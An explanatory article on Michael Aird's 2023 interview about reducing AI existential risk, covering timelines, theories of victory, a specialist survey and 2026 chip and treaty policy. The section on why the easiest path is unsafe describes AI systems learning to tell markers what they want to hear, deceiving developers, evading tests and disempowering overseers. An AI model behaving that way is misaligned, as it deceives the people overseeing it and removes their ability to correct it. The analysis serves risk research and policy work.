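# Michael Aird on strategies for reducing existential risk from AI: the 2023 Hear This Idea interview

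## The interview and Aird's case for working on AI risk

Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* is a podcast interview of more than three hours, released in June 2023 as episode 64. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Aird works on AI governance, which covers everything that shapes how people build and use AI, such as laws, company policies and treaties, except the technical work of making systems safe. The hosts, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, wanted to know what someone worried about the risk should do. Most of the conversation is about how to work that out, but it starts with the reasons to worry.

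Three years and three months before the recording, Aird was teaching mathematics in a secondary school. He had a psychology degree and no background in computer science or international relations. By 2023, after research jobs on nuclear risk and long-term strategy, he was co-leading the AI governance and strategy team of about eight people at the think tank Rethink Priorities. One team member had traced how quickly advances in large language models spread between developers. Others were studying the effects of American export controls on China, or compiling a database of policies that the US government might adopt in the next five to ten years, which nobody in the field had yet done.

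Later that year the team took the name Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Rethink Priorities (2023) described IAPS as having "evolved out of" the team, and IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board. Aird, a co-founder, later became an associate director at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He is now AI programme director at the funder Longview Philanthropy and leads its AI grantmaking, according to its staff profile *Michael Aird*.

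### Five claims

Aird ranks AI risk among the top five or so problems, and thinks additional work on it is about as valuable as additional work on preventing the worst pandemics. He does not think everyone should work on AI. He came to the problem gradually from an interest in malaria and extreme poverty. His case has five steps, which he offered as a sketch with pointers to the literature, and he said he would not properly justify them.

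1. Transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, is very likely possible.
2. Several skilled and well-funded groups are trying to build it.
3. Sooner or later one of them will probably succeed.
4. This could plausibly happen within ten years and is likely within 50.
5. The easiest way to build it is unsafe, so an existential catastrophe is plausible.

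Aird treats humans as an existence proof that AI could bring about a change like the Industrial Revolution. Humans carried out that revolution, they are arrangements of atoms, and he sees no reason why only a biological arrangement could do it. Moorhouse compared this with birds, which showed people that flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane. Aird added that planes don't fly the way birds do, so AI may not have to work the way brains do.

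His example of what would count, taken from the writer Holden Karnofsky, is a system that can do research and development as well as a top scientist. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer with enough hardware to train it could then run a great many copies. Together, those copies could have an effect on the scale of an industrial revolution. In his view, GPT-4, the most impressive system at the time, fell short of this.

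Aird named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as developers, all of which saw themselves as aiming to build AI about as capable as humans in general. He thought governments mattered as regulators and funders. He did not think they were building such systems in any significant way, and he hoped they wouldn't start. He thought the most likely thing to stop every developer was another disaster happening first. He thought any really good future would eventually include such AI, but he saw no need to rush.

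### How soon

Aird's best guess was roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2040, but he would not have been shocked if it took five years or 120. His estimate is close to an average of other people's forecasts. He relied on a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Literature review of TAI timelines*, in which Sevilla (2023) picked out the most compelling published forecast of each type. One was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computation needed to train a transformative system by comparison with biological processes such as evolution. Another was Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which deliberately leaves out how AI works and bases its forecast roughly on how long people have been trying without success. The forecasting group Samotsvety used its members' judgement, and Epoch AI gives its median as 2043.

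He also cited a survey in which mainstream machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of powerful AI by about 2060, and one he ran with a colleague in which specialists in AI risk gave the same chance by about 2042. Selection probably explains some of the gap, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on AI risk.

In his own planning he used a different date, acting somewhat as if there were a 50% chance of AI arriving by 2030, because his work would matter more if AI came early. Fewer people would have had time to help, and society would be less prepared, so the danger would be greater. As a made-up example, someone who gives a 20% chance to arrival by 2030, and thinks an hour's work counts four times as much in that case, should divide their effort as though the chance were 50%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Aird cautioned that the tilt towards early dates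 should not be massive.

Forecasts have since moved much closer to the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

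Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

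The dates had already been moving earlier. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

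None of these milestones exactly matches what Aird meant by transformative AI, but AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would surely qualify. If the November forecast is roughly right, his median of 2040 was more than a decade too late, and even 2030, the date he acted on, was slightly late. However, the forecasters revised their estimates sharply in one quarter and may do so again.

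### Why the easiest path is unsafe

For his fifth claim, Aird drew on Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra considers a training method called human feedback on diverse tasks, in which developers train one large neural network to master many kinds of difficult work at once and use people's judgements of its output to steer the training. She regards this as the most straightforward route to transformative AI because it would require very little technical innovation.

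Human judges make mistakes, and training can reward an AI system for repeating them. In Aird's example, Moorhouse is sure the answer to some question is X. The system has worked out that the answer is Y, but can also predict that Moorhouse won't be persuaded. It is rewarded for saying X and penalized for saying Y, so training strengthens whatever in the network led it to say X. A weak system could not exploit this reliably. But developers want a system capable enough to do valuable work, and such a system would probably also understand that it is an AI in training and that particular people are marking its answers. It could then get more reward by spending some effort on working out what the marker believes. Aird stressed that this requires no malice or consciousness, only the same sort of prediction as predicting which tree the apples grow on.

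Getting from there to a takeover is a longer step. If training leaves a system aiming at whatever would have earned the most reward, its overseers will sometimes hold it back, and the surest way to prevent that is to remove their ability to do so. The argument depends on that condition. Training on human approval usually rewards honest answers too, and the mechanism Aird described doesn't settle whether a network would end up pursuing reward itself or acquire a general habit of honesty with some bad exceptions. The evidence for small deceptions is therefore better than the evidence for a takeover. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky goes further than "plausible" and argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

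People in the field call this accident risk because no human intends the harm. Aird found the label slightly odd, since the system may be acting deliberately. In such a case, the system lacks intent alignment, meaning it isn't trying to do what its operator wants.

A system can have that property and still be part of a catastrophe. In misuse, the operator tells the system to do something terrible, and it does. Aird admitted that structural risk is harder to pin down, and pointed to Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He asked listeners to imagine AI assistants in every institution, speeding everything up and building new systems on top of old ones, until the whole world is like the financial system, too fast and intricate for anyone to follow. In this scenario, people are no longer in control, even though no machine has seized power, and the world drifts to a result that is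 "not awful, but it's not good".

Aird would put most of the effort into accident risk for now, because the first way things can go wrong is that a system fails to do what even one person wants. Moorhouse added that nobody can successfully misuse a powerful system until somebody can control it. Aird agreed only "to some extent", and wanted some work on the other dangers to start immediately. That seems right, since a developer might control a system well enough to do great harm with it but not well enough to make it safe.

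### Would companies not be careful anyway?

Moorhouse objected that a company that wants to stay in business has every reason to build in safeguards. Part of the answer is that by "default" Cotra means what happens if companies keep racing and fix only the problems that are easy to see. They might not do this, since governments could force them to slow down, the companies could make a pact, researchers could refuse to take part, or chip makers could refuse to sell. Aird counted all of these as reasons for hope, but he thought of them mainly as things that somebody has to make happen. He said it would be crazy to be more than 99% sure that things would go well without people making that their goal.

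Righetti suggested that self-interest should be enough to deter a chief executive who would die along with everyone else. Aird replied with a toy model in which a company can develop its system quickly, make a lot of money and raise existential risk by one percentage point, or wait and lower the risk by one point. Racing adds only a small amount to the executive's own chance of dying, and people regularly accept small risks of death to get something they want, such as when they drive to work.

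A leader who considers only private interests will race whenever G > p × L, where G is the private gain, p is the added probability of catastrophe and L is the leader's own loss if it happens. Everyone else would want that leader to wait whenever G < p × W, where W is the loss to the whole world (leaving aside whatever others gain from having the AI sooner). Because W is billions of times larger than L, both conditions hold for a vast range of gains. At p = 1%, the leader accepts a 1% chance of dying and imposes about 80 million expected deaths on other people, not counting the loss of the future.

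Competition makes this worse. Holding back removes less of the danger if a rival will go ahead regardless, and each company can use that to justify continuing. Aird also thought that many of the people involved had not looked at the evidence for the risk, or had not taken it in emotionally. The toy model, however, assumes a leader who knows p. A leader who came to believe that p was 30% might well stop out of pure self-interest, so persuading people of the facts can reduce the need for altruism.

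### Is the outcome already settled?

Aird estimated about a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years. He put little weight on this number, had not thought about it much, and said it was "mostly based on deference" to other people. It therefore adds almost nothing as evidence, because counting it alongside the estimates of the people he deferred to would count the same opinions twice. But his argument doesn't depend on the estimate. People wear seat belts against a much smaller chance of a crash, and he thought that even a 1% chance of everyone dying could justify a great deal of effort.

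Later in the interview, Aird said that humanity will probably be all right but "by default we're absolutely screwed". This is consistent with the number, because by "default" he meant a naive extrapolation of the present, and he expected more and more people to work to change it.

Righetti had offered an encouraging way to look at such a number. He described the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with effort. Each additional person helps in the steep middle, while extra work achieves nothing at the bottom, where failure is certain, or at the top, where nothing more needs doing. Aird agreed that humanity is probably somewhere in the broad middle, with only a few hundred people focused on the problem, and noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, places humanity near the bottom.

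But then he raised a difficulty for his own position. A risk estimate of 25% may reflect ignorance about facts that are already fixed, such as how hard alignment is or whether relations between the US and China are bound to get worse, so it does not show that people can still change the outcome. In the extreme case, OpenAI has a finished model that will either kill everyone or solve everything when it is released tomorrow. An outsider might call that a 50% risk, but there would be nothing left to do about it.

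An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the value of the work. Say there is a 65% chance that the world is already safe, a 15% chance that it is already doomed, and a 20% chance that the outcome is still open, in which case catastrophe is as likely as not. The total risk is 0.15 + (0.20 × 0.5), or 25%. A research programme that would cut the risk by one percentage point if the outcome is open, and by nothing otherwise, lowers the total by 0.2 percentage points. If the outcome were certainly open, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the same programme would lower the total by a full percentage point. The total risk is 25% in both cases, so people can't work out from it alone how much good their work would do.

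Aird conceded that this counts against working on AI risk, and said that it also applies to pandemics and many other causes. He still thought that people could do a lot in expectation. He is probably right if the question is whether AI deserves any attention at all, because if the stakes are as large as he believes, the work is worth doing even with a fifth of the expected benefit. By his own ranking, the choice between AI and another large risk is closer, and the share of futures that are still open could decide that choice.

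## Choosing a route to a good outcome: theories of victory and threat models

For the futures that are still open, Aird's aim was to solve intent alignment and to make sure people use AI systems very well, which at a minimum means nobody tells them to launch all the nukes. He also hoped for a "long reflection", a period in which a good share of humanity carefully works out what it wants to do with the future and then does it. He thought this might not belong in the aim, but also that it might be nearly the whole aim, because plenty of people will work on survival and almost nobody will work on the long reflection.

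For this to work, nearly everyone able to build or use these systems has to be responsible. That includes anyone who could start a lab within six months and any government that could commandeer one. Responsible developers also need money, or someone else will reach the frontier first. They need enough time to work carefully, and they need to know they have it, since a company with a comfortable lead may still rush if it suspects a secret rival. Aird saw a significant chance that even the responsible choice would be very risky, such as releasing a doubtful system because somebody worse is about to release theirs.

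Aird therefore wanted fewer developers at the frontier and more time. He especially wanted a slowdown later on, when people would have more advanced systems to study, use on the problem, and show to a president. Moorhouse asked whether the field had a plan for getting there. Aird replied that it had "a portfolio of decent plans", and that nobody could be very confident in any of them.

### Five theories of victory

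A theory of victory is a high-level account of how humanity could plausibly get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. Aird described five, drawing mostly on his team's survey of specialists. All five require a great deal of alignment research.

Under **an international regime**, countries would agree on limits to AI development, check compliance, and enforce the limits against violators. Aird's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency and the treaties around it, which have helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He insisted on the word "regime" because it might consist of ten interlocking bodies rather than one agency. Detection is the hard part, because AI chips are made of much the same materials as laptops and phones, whereas nuclear weapons depend on a distinctive radioactive material. Algorithms also keep improving, so a given system needs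 less hardware over time, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

**A US-led coalition.** The United States, probably with allies, uses its influence to stop unsafe development. It could restrict exports of AI hardware, limit the publication of algorithmic advances, and use satellites to look for data centres. Karnofsky, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, thinks people dismiss global standards too quickly because treaties are so hard. He points out that the US has imposed its wishes on other countries without treaties, through soft power, threats and cyberwarfare. But such pressure could provoke the kind of conflict that makes everyone reckless. It also requires a US government that understands that an AI system can act against its own builders and doesn't see AI purely as a contest over who is in charge.

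**Self-regulation by leading labs.** In this scenario, enough of the top companies put safety first, talk to each other and settle on best practices. A body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology turns these into an industry standard, which the government later makes law. Karnofsky imagines starting with a crude voluntary rule. If a model looks able to copy itself and survive in the wild, the company won't deploy it, or train anything much bigger, without strong assurances about security and alignment. Companies could game such a rule, but he expects it to change their behaviour anyway, partly because holdouts would struggle to attract staff and customers. He also takes seriously the risk that it slows careful companies and lets careless ones overtake them. Aird worried that antitrust law might forbid rivals to agree not to race.

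**One lab with a minimal aligned system.** A single developer builds an AI just capable enough to reduce the danger substantially, and uses it to do so. It should be no more capable than that, because greater capability may make alignment harder and makes failure worse. People often call this a "pivotal act". Aird disliked the phrase because it suggests a single dramatic act, and the usual examples are things like nanobots that melt the world's AI chips. The system might instead do alignment research or help set up the international regime. He thought a hundred copies of himself, three times as smart and never sleeping, would have a much easier time arranging the treaty.

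If people built an intent-aligned system and stopped it from spreading straight away to someone who would use it to kill everyone, they would end only the acute danger. The theory also requires the world to trust one company's leaders. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, thinks a careful lab with a lead of several months could do a lot of good. He admits that outsiders can't reliably tell whether a lab's leaders will behave well, because until the systems are dangerous there is always a case for moving fast now to do good later.

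**Muddling through** means that humanity tries many ways of reducing the risk, makes its institutions more competent and adaptable, and takes the right steps for each year as it comes. Much of the hope for this route lies in defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Every slice has holes, but with enough slices no hole goes all the way through. As an invented example, if five safeguards each stop 70% of dangerous events, about 0.24% of events get past all five when the safeguards fail independently (0.3⁵), but 30% do when they all fail in the same cases. Independence is doubtful, because a system that can tell when people are testing it might defeat several safeguards for that same reason. Aird recommended defence in depth for every route.

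### From routes to actions

Righetti asked whether people could pursue all five at once. Aird answered "some yes, some no" and suggested a three-layer method for telling which.

The top layer is a set of theories of victory, each with a weight. Each theory has perhaps five to 30 intermediate goals below it. For the US-led coalition, these would include a government that takes the risk seriously and the technical means to see who is training what. The bottom layer consists of concrete actions, such as approaching particular chip companies and agencies with specific requests. One goal can help several theories and hurt others, so the structure isn't quite a tree. Aird imagined showing these effects with green and red arrows of different thicknesses.

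He gave example weights of 20% for the US-led route, 15% for the multilateral one and 10% for the lab-led one, and left the rest open. The scores in this table are purely illustrative and run from −2 (very harmful) to +2 (very helpful).

| Intermediate goal or policy | US-led (20%) | Multilateral (15%) | Lab-led (10%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that lets people track AI chips | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0.70 |
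| US chip export controls of October 2022 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.10 |

The total for chip tracking is (0.20 × 2) + (0.15 × 2) = 0.70, and for the export controls it is (0.20 × 2) − (0.15 × 2) = 0.10. If the multilateral weight rises to 25%, at the expense of routes outside the table, chip tracking rises to 0.90 and the controls fall to −0.10. On these scores, someone undecided between American leadership and a treaty can still support chip tracking, but would have to decide before supporting the controls, because their total is positive only while the US-led route has the larger weight.

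This result depends mostly on the score of −2, and Aird gave reasons on both sides. The controls were an aggressive move that raised tension with China, but they might also have given the US leverage to bring China into a regime. If the score were +1, the total at the original weights would be 0.55. That is a bigger change than the ten-point shift in weight produced, and nobody can work out the right score by arithmetic. The calculation also leaves out 55% of the weight and treats the routes as separate, although a US-led coalition might well grow into a treaty. Aird did not expect anyone to plug in all the numbers, and said they wouldn't be very robust if someone did. The exercise is probably most useful for finding out what two people disagree about.

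Making governments more aware of AI risk can also create a conflict, though a less obvious one than the conflict over export controls. The US-led route depends on that awareness, but officials who don't understand the technical details might step in before the labs have worked out good practices, and write the wrong ones into law. Aird thought this could do even more damage to the route that relies on a single lab.

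### What the weights measure

A theory of victory's weight is the share of attention it should get, which depends on how much difference extra work would make. This can differ from the probability that the theory comes true. For example, a team's work might raise one route's chance of success from 60% to 61%, or another's from 5% to 8%. If success on either route is equally valuable, the team should choose the second, even though it will probably fail. Aird added that weight and probability can also differ because a route may be likely to succeed mainly in worlds that weren't very dangerous in the first place.

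The right weights also depend on unknown facts. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three broad strategies under different assumptions about how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment is. International cooperation on development does best with long timelines and easier alignment. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable if timelines are shorter or alignment is moderately hard, though this strategy itself creates the most risk. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short, but it is the least feasible. The much shorter timelines forecast in 2026 therefore count against relying on slow cooperation, but choosing between a race for advantage and a moratorium still requires a view on how hard alignment is.

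### Reasoning from threat models

The method also works in reverse. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how things could go badly wrong, and someone who has one can look for a step to block. Aird improvised four:

- Companies rush for profit and don't understand that their systems might deceive them.
- A couple of companies do understand, but others are racing, so they "correctly but catastrophically" keep racing too.
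- Governments get heavily involved in a militarized way, and then they rush.
- Researchers publish so much, and computing improves so much, that a random university lab can build something dangerous.

Better information might fix the first of these, but not the second, where the companies already have it. An agreement among the leading companies might fix the second, but it wouldn't address the university lab.

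Moorhouse suggested that threat models are more useful when the danger is small or comes from a few specific scenarios, and theories of victory when things go badly by default and only a few distinctive paths lead to safety. Aird roughly agreed, but his own view didn't fit neatly, since he expected a good outcome but by an intricate path. Moorhouse then proposed asking how intricate and distinctive the good and bad paths are, rather than how likely. That seems a better test, because if nearly all the danger came from theft of one company's model, a person could work on security without any view about treaties.

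Aird wanted researchers to spend at least some time on both methods, and the two combine well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, uses loss of control, misuse and war as its main criteria for judging strategies. A US-led coalition could look good on misuse, because fewer groups would have powerful systems, but bad on war.

### Does anyone need a theory of victory?

Karnofsky prefers a playbook to a plan. In his view, a plan suits projects like starting a company, which are sure to fail unless several specific things happen. He doesn't think AI is like that, because he sees a real chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field stops growing and has no surprising insights. His playbook consists of alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful lab, and information security. Some success with any of these helps a little, even if the others are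 going badly. He thinks most people can choose among them by personal fit.

This works well for security against theft, which helps on almost any route. It works less well for something like the export controls, where a person who judges each play by itself could miss the damage it does to another. Karnofsky's approach is simpler, and probably good enough for work that doesn't conflict with other plays.

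Katzke and Bullock argued the opposite in a 2024 essay, which is optional reading in the *Visions of Victory* unit of a BlueDot course on AI. They want people in AI governance to state their theory of victory openly, partly because different groups may be pursuing incompatible ones without noticing. They compare this to chess, where a beginner often does better by learning one sound opening than by memorizing every trap.

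Katzke and Bullock set a stricter standard than Aird. A theory needs an endgame, in which existential risk stays negligible for a very long time, and a plausible strategy for reaching it that people can act on. They insist on "negligible" because small risks accumulate. A 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. By this standard, a lab that ends the acute danger has only gained time, and muddling through offers little guidance on what to do. They discuss three candidates without choosing among them. One is an indefinite moratorium on AI beyond some threshold. Another is an "AI Leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce safety on everyone. The third is defensive acceleration, developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology.

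A commenter objected that theories of victory come from warfare, where strategists build them by studying what failed in earlier wars, and that AI has no earlier wars to study. Katzke and Bullock had used nuclear weapons as their precedent, including Bertrand Russell's proposal that the US exploit its brief monopoly to force other countries to disarm. The commenter replied that Soviet spies at Los Alamos had ended that monopoly, and that AI would leak in the same way. The precedent is weak in places. Thieves can copy a trained model, which they can't do with a bomb, and nuclear weapons don't pursue goals of their own. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate that a given route will succeed, but not much of a reason to stop asking whether two policies undermine each other, since people can notice that without a past campaign to study.

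The institute that grew out of Aird's team extended his method in an early 2026 report, *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, in which Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine "strategic visions". They subjectively rate each vision on its feasibility and its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. According to BlueDot, they also map the visions by how much control governments have and how centralized development is. Concentration of power is a useful addition to Aird's scheme because it counts most against the routes that put one lab or one country in charge.

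Delaney and colleagues also add a layer above Aird's three for open factual questions whose answers should determine which vision a person holds, such as how fast AI progresses and how much it changes the balance between countries. They then check policy objectives against the visions, and find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of them. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Chip tracking and export controls differ in the same way.

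### Timing, and the routes in late 2026

Aird expected a "crunch time", a later period in which urgency, strategic clarity and public attention are all unusually high. Some work can wait until then, because a hundred people can do it quickly in parallel. Other work has to be done in sequence, so extra people don't speed it up much.

Treaties mostly belong to the slow kind. Aird thought a treaty was less likely than lab-led efforts to succeed in a big way. He still wanted more work on treaties in 2023 than those odds alone would justify, because companies can change their norms faster than many countries can build a rigid structure. If the prospects looked even worse in four years, people could stop, and starting would still have been the right decision even though the work had turned out to be a waste.

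Those four years end in 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project now expects AI to overtake the best human researchers. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, which would make the timing even harder. If so, diplomats need draft terms and tested ways of verifying them before the crisis, because the political will it creates would come too late for them to spend years developing these.

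The international route is still at the stage of appeals. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the US nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

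After a summit in September, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* offers a model based partly on the two countries' existing military maritime consultations. Such a channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Meanwhile, the US has loosened its controls on chip exports to China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of some advanced chips. Muddling through requires governments to keep up, but almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) for a July report agreed that they aren't doing so.

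The labs have moved furthest, at least in what they propose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This is close to the path from company practice to law that Aird described. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring AI ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much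 of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

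## Choosing intermediate goals: what a survey of 107 specialists favoured

Aird's method needs a list of intermediate goals, and for years the field could not agree on one. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Luke Muehlhauser (2023) recalled writing two years earlier that it was "difficult to know" which goals, if achieved, would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome. This mattered in practice because he worked at Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, and a funder can't sensibly pay for a chip-tracking project, for example, without knowing whether it would help or hurt.

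Open Philanthropy commissioned Aird and his colleague Max Räuker to survey specialists about intermediate goals. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), posted under their forum names, reports that they sent a questionnaire to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. They chose people they had reason to think knew about "longtermist" AI governance, the branch of the field most concerned with humanity's long-run future. Aird thought respondents spent an average of several hours on the questionnaire.

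The questionnaire listed 53 goals. To show how specific a goal should be, Aird and Räuker gave an example from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents imagined Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on each goal for at least five years and rated their reaction from −3 (worried) to +3 (excited). They also said how likely a fair amount of further research or debate was to change their answer, which Aird called robustness.

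Aird and Räuker shared the full results on request and asked readers to follow a policy for sharing them further. In July 2023 Aird opened the results folder to anyone with the link but kept the policy. He discussed the main findings publicly in the interview.

### What respondents liked and disliked

Aird singled out five goals from near the top of the ranking:

- Better security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world. Developers train the most advanced systems on huge numbers of specialised chips linked together in one place, and nobody can enforce a treaty on AI without knowing where those places are.
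- More people at the top labs in democracies believing that very advanced AI poses massive threats.
- More US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips. Such features could make chips harder to hack, and let an outsider tell where a chip is and how its owner is using it without walking through the building.
- Better coordination among the top labs. Aird thought this achieves almost nothing by itself, but companies that talk to each other can agree on standards faster than a government can write them.
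- Less conflict between great powers. Aird's precedent was the Manhattan Project, whose leaders went ahead with the first bomb test although some of the scientists had raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. He doubted that they would have done so in peacetime.

The top 15 or so goals also included liability for AI companies when their products cause harm, government funding for research on making AI systems reliable and understandable, and a norm against publishing every result immediately.

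Respondents could also suggest their own goals. Most of their suggestions, such as slowing progress in AI capabilities or helping policymakers decide well, were vaguer than the listed goals. A more concrete one was to set up and support third-party auditors to check models and companies for danger.

The specialists disliked anything that seemed likely to speed AI up, such as more government spending on general AI research and development. Aird and Räuker had included some goals they expected to do badly, because a few people were pursuing them in the hope of reducing existential risk, and Aird wanted to be able to tell those people to stop and think. Muehlhauser had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but by April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they probably bring transformative AI closer.

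### How much they agreed

The standard deviation of the scores, or how far answers typically lay from the average, was about 1.3 points, though Aird wasn't certain of his statistics. One point is the distance between "a little excited" and "moderately excited". The standard deviation would have been 2 if everyone had picked a score at random, and 3 if half had chosen one end of the scale and half the other. So respondents agreed a good deal more than they would have by chance, but not closely.

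For example, if a goal averaged +1 and the answers followed a bell curve, about 12% of respondents would be at least a little worried about it and another 23% would be neutral. A funder could reasonably go ahead with such a goal, but should expect some well-informed people to call it a mistake.

The goals' rough positions matter much more than their exact order. With 107 answers and a standard deviation of 1.3, the margin of error on a goal's average score is about 0.25 points either way, so a gap of 0.1 between two goals could easily be due to chance. Aird guessed that a lot of people would swap the goals ranked first and twelfth.

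Robustness ratings fell around the middle of the scale, so the typical respondent was fairly open to changing their mind. Aird distinguished this from disagreement because the two call for different work. When people are confident but divided, he would interview them and arrange debates to find out what they disagree about. When everyone is unsure, someone needs to do the basic research, or at least define the goal better, since some of the listed goals were vague. For goals that people confidently favour, the useful research is on how to achieve them. Even then, a good goal can be a poor use of extra effort. He thought reducing great-power conflict was fairly robustly good but probably low leverage, because it is hard and many people are already trying.

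### What the scores can support

Aird wanted people to take the results with "a big grain of salt" and called the respondents semi-experts, to the extent that the field has experts. He also stressed that the results assumed a sensible funder. Every goal could plausibly do harm, and he described all of them as "kind of worrying if just wildly swung at".

The 47% response rate is probably not the biggest problem. If respondents rated a goal +1.5 on average, the average for all 229 people would still be positive unless those who didn't reply would have averaged below about −1.3. Such a large difference is possible but would be strange among people chosen for the same expertise.

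Aird and Räuker looked for people who knew the longtermist side of the field, most of whom already took existential risk from AI seriously, so the survey can't help anyone decide whether that risk is real. The respondents also read the same essays and meet at the same conferences, so their 107 answers are worth less than 107 independent judgements, for the same reason that Aird's 25% estimate added so little.

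The scores also don't map directly onto the table of theories of victory and goals, because respondents described their theories of victory but didn't rate the goals separately for each one. A high average could mean that a goal helps under every theory, or only that it helps a lot under the one most respondents had in mind.

Aird and Räuker left out most field-building, efforts to make the community larger and more expert, because its value seemed too obvious to need a survey. Its absence from the ranking is therefore not evidence against it. Respondents also judged where a funder's money would be useful, which can differ from where another person's career would be.

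Timing also limits the survey, because almost all the answers came after the American chip export controls of October 2022 but before the release of ChatGPT and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a large funder of the field. Aird thought that by mid-2023 people would have been keener on raising awareness in labs and governments, because the public was by then discussing the risk anyway.

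Righetti wondered whether computing had done well only because chips were in the news. Aird replied that senior people in AI strategy were already saying the field needed to work on computing at a closed conference in September 2022, a month before the export controls. This is a good answer about the controls but a weaker one about the CHIPS Act, which Righetti had also mentioned and which had become law that August. Righetti then pointed out that headlines can be a good reason to act, since they may show that governments are ready to listen. Aird partly agreed, but he ranked long-term strategy above whatever opportunities happened to be open.

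Despite these caveats, Aird thought the survey should make people bolder. People in the field had spent a couple of years saying how hard it was to know what to do, but the survey identified several goals that most respondents liked. He took this as a mandate for sensible people to go ahead with a plan once they had checked it with a few others.

### Chips: from a survey answer to a defence bill

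Muehlhauser published his 12 policy ideas a month after the survey came out. They included mandatory security features on the most advanced chips, tracking of those chips, and licences for assembling large clusters of them. He cited the survey and worked for its sponsor, so his list is not independent support, but it shows what the sponsor's staff were willing to recommend by then.

Part of this is now close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from getting advanced AI chips into China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could have to verify where their chips are through inspections, company attestations or "pings". In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since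 no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, provided that the reply comes from that chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that they could of course do it. Nvidia did not confirm this or put it in writing. But at the end of the month it announced that cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

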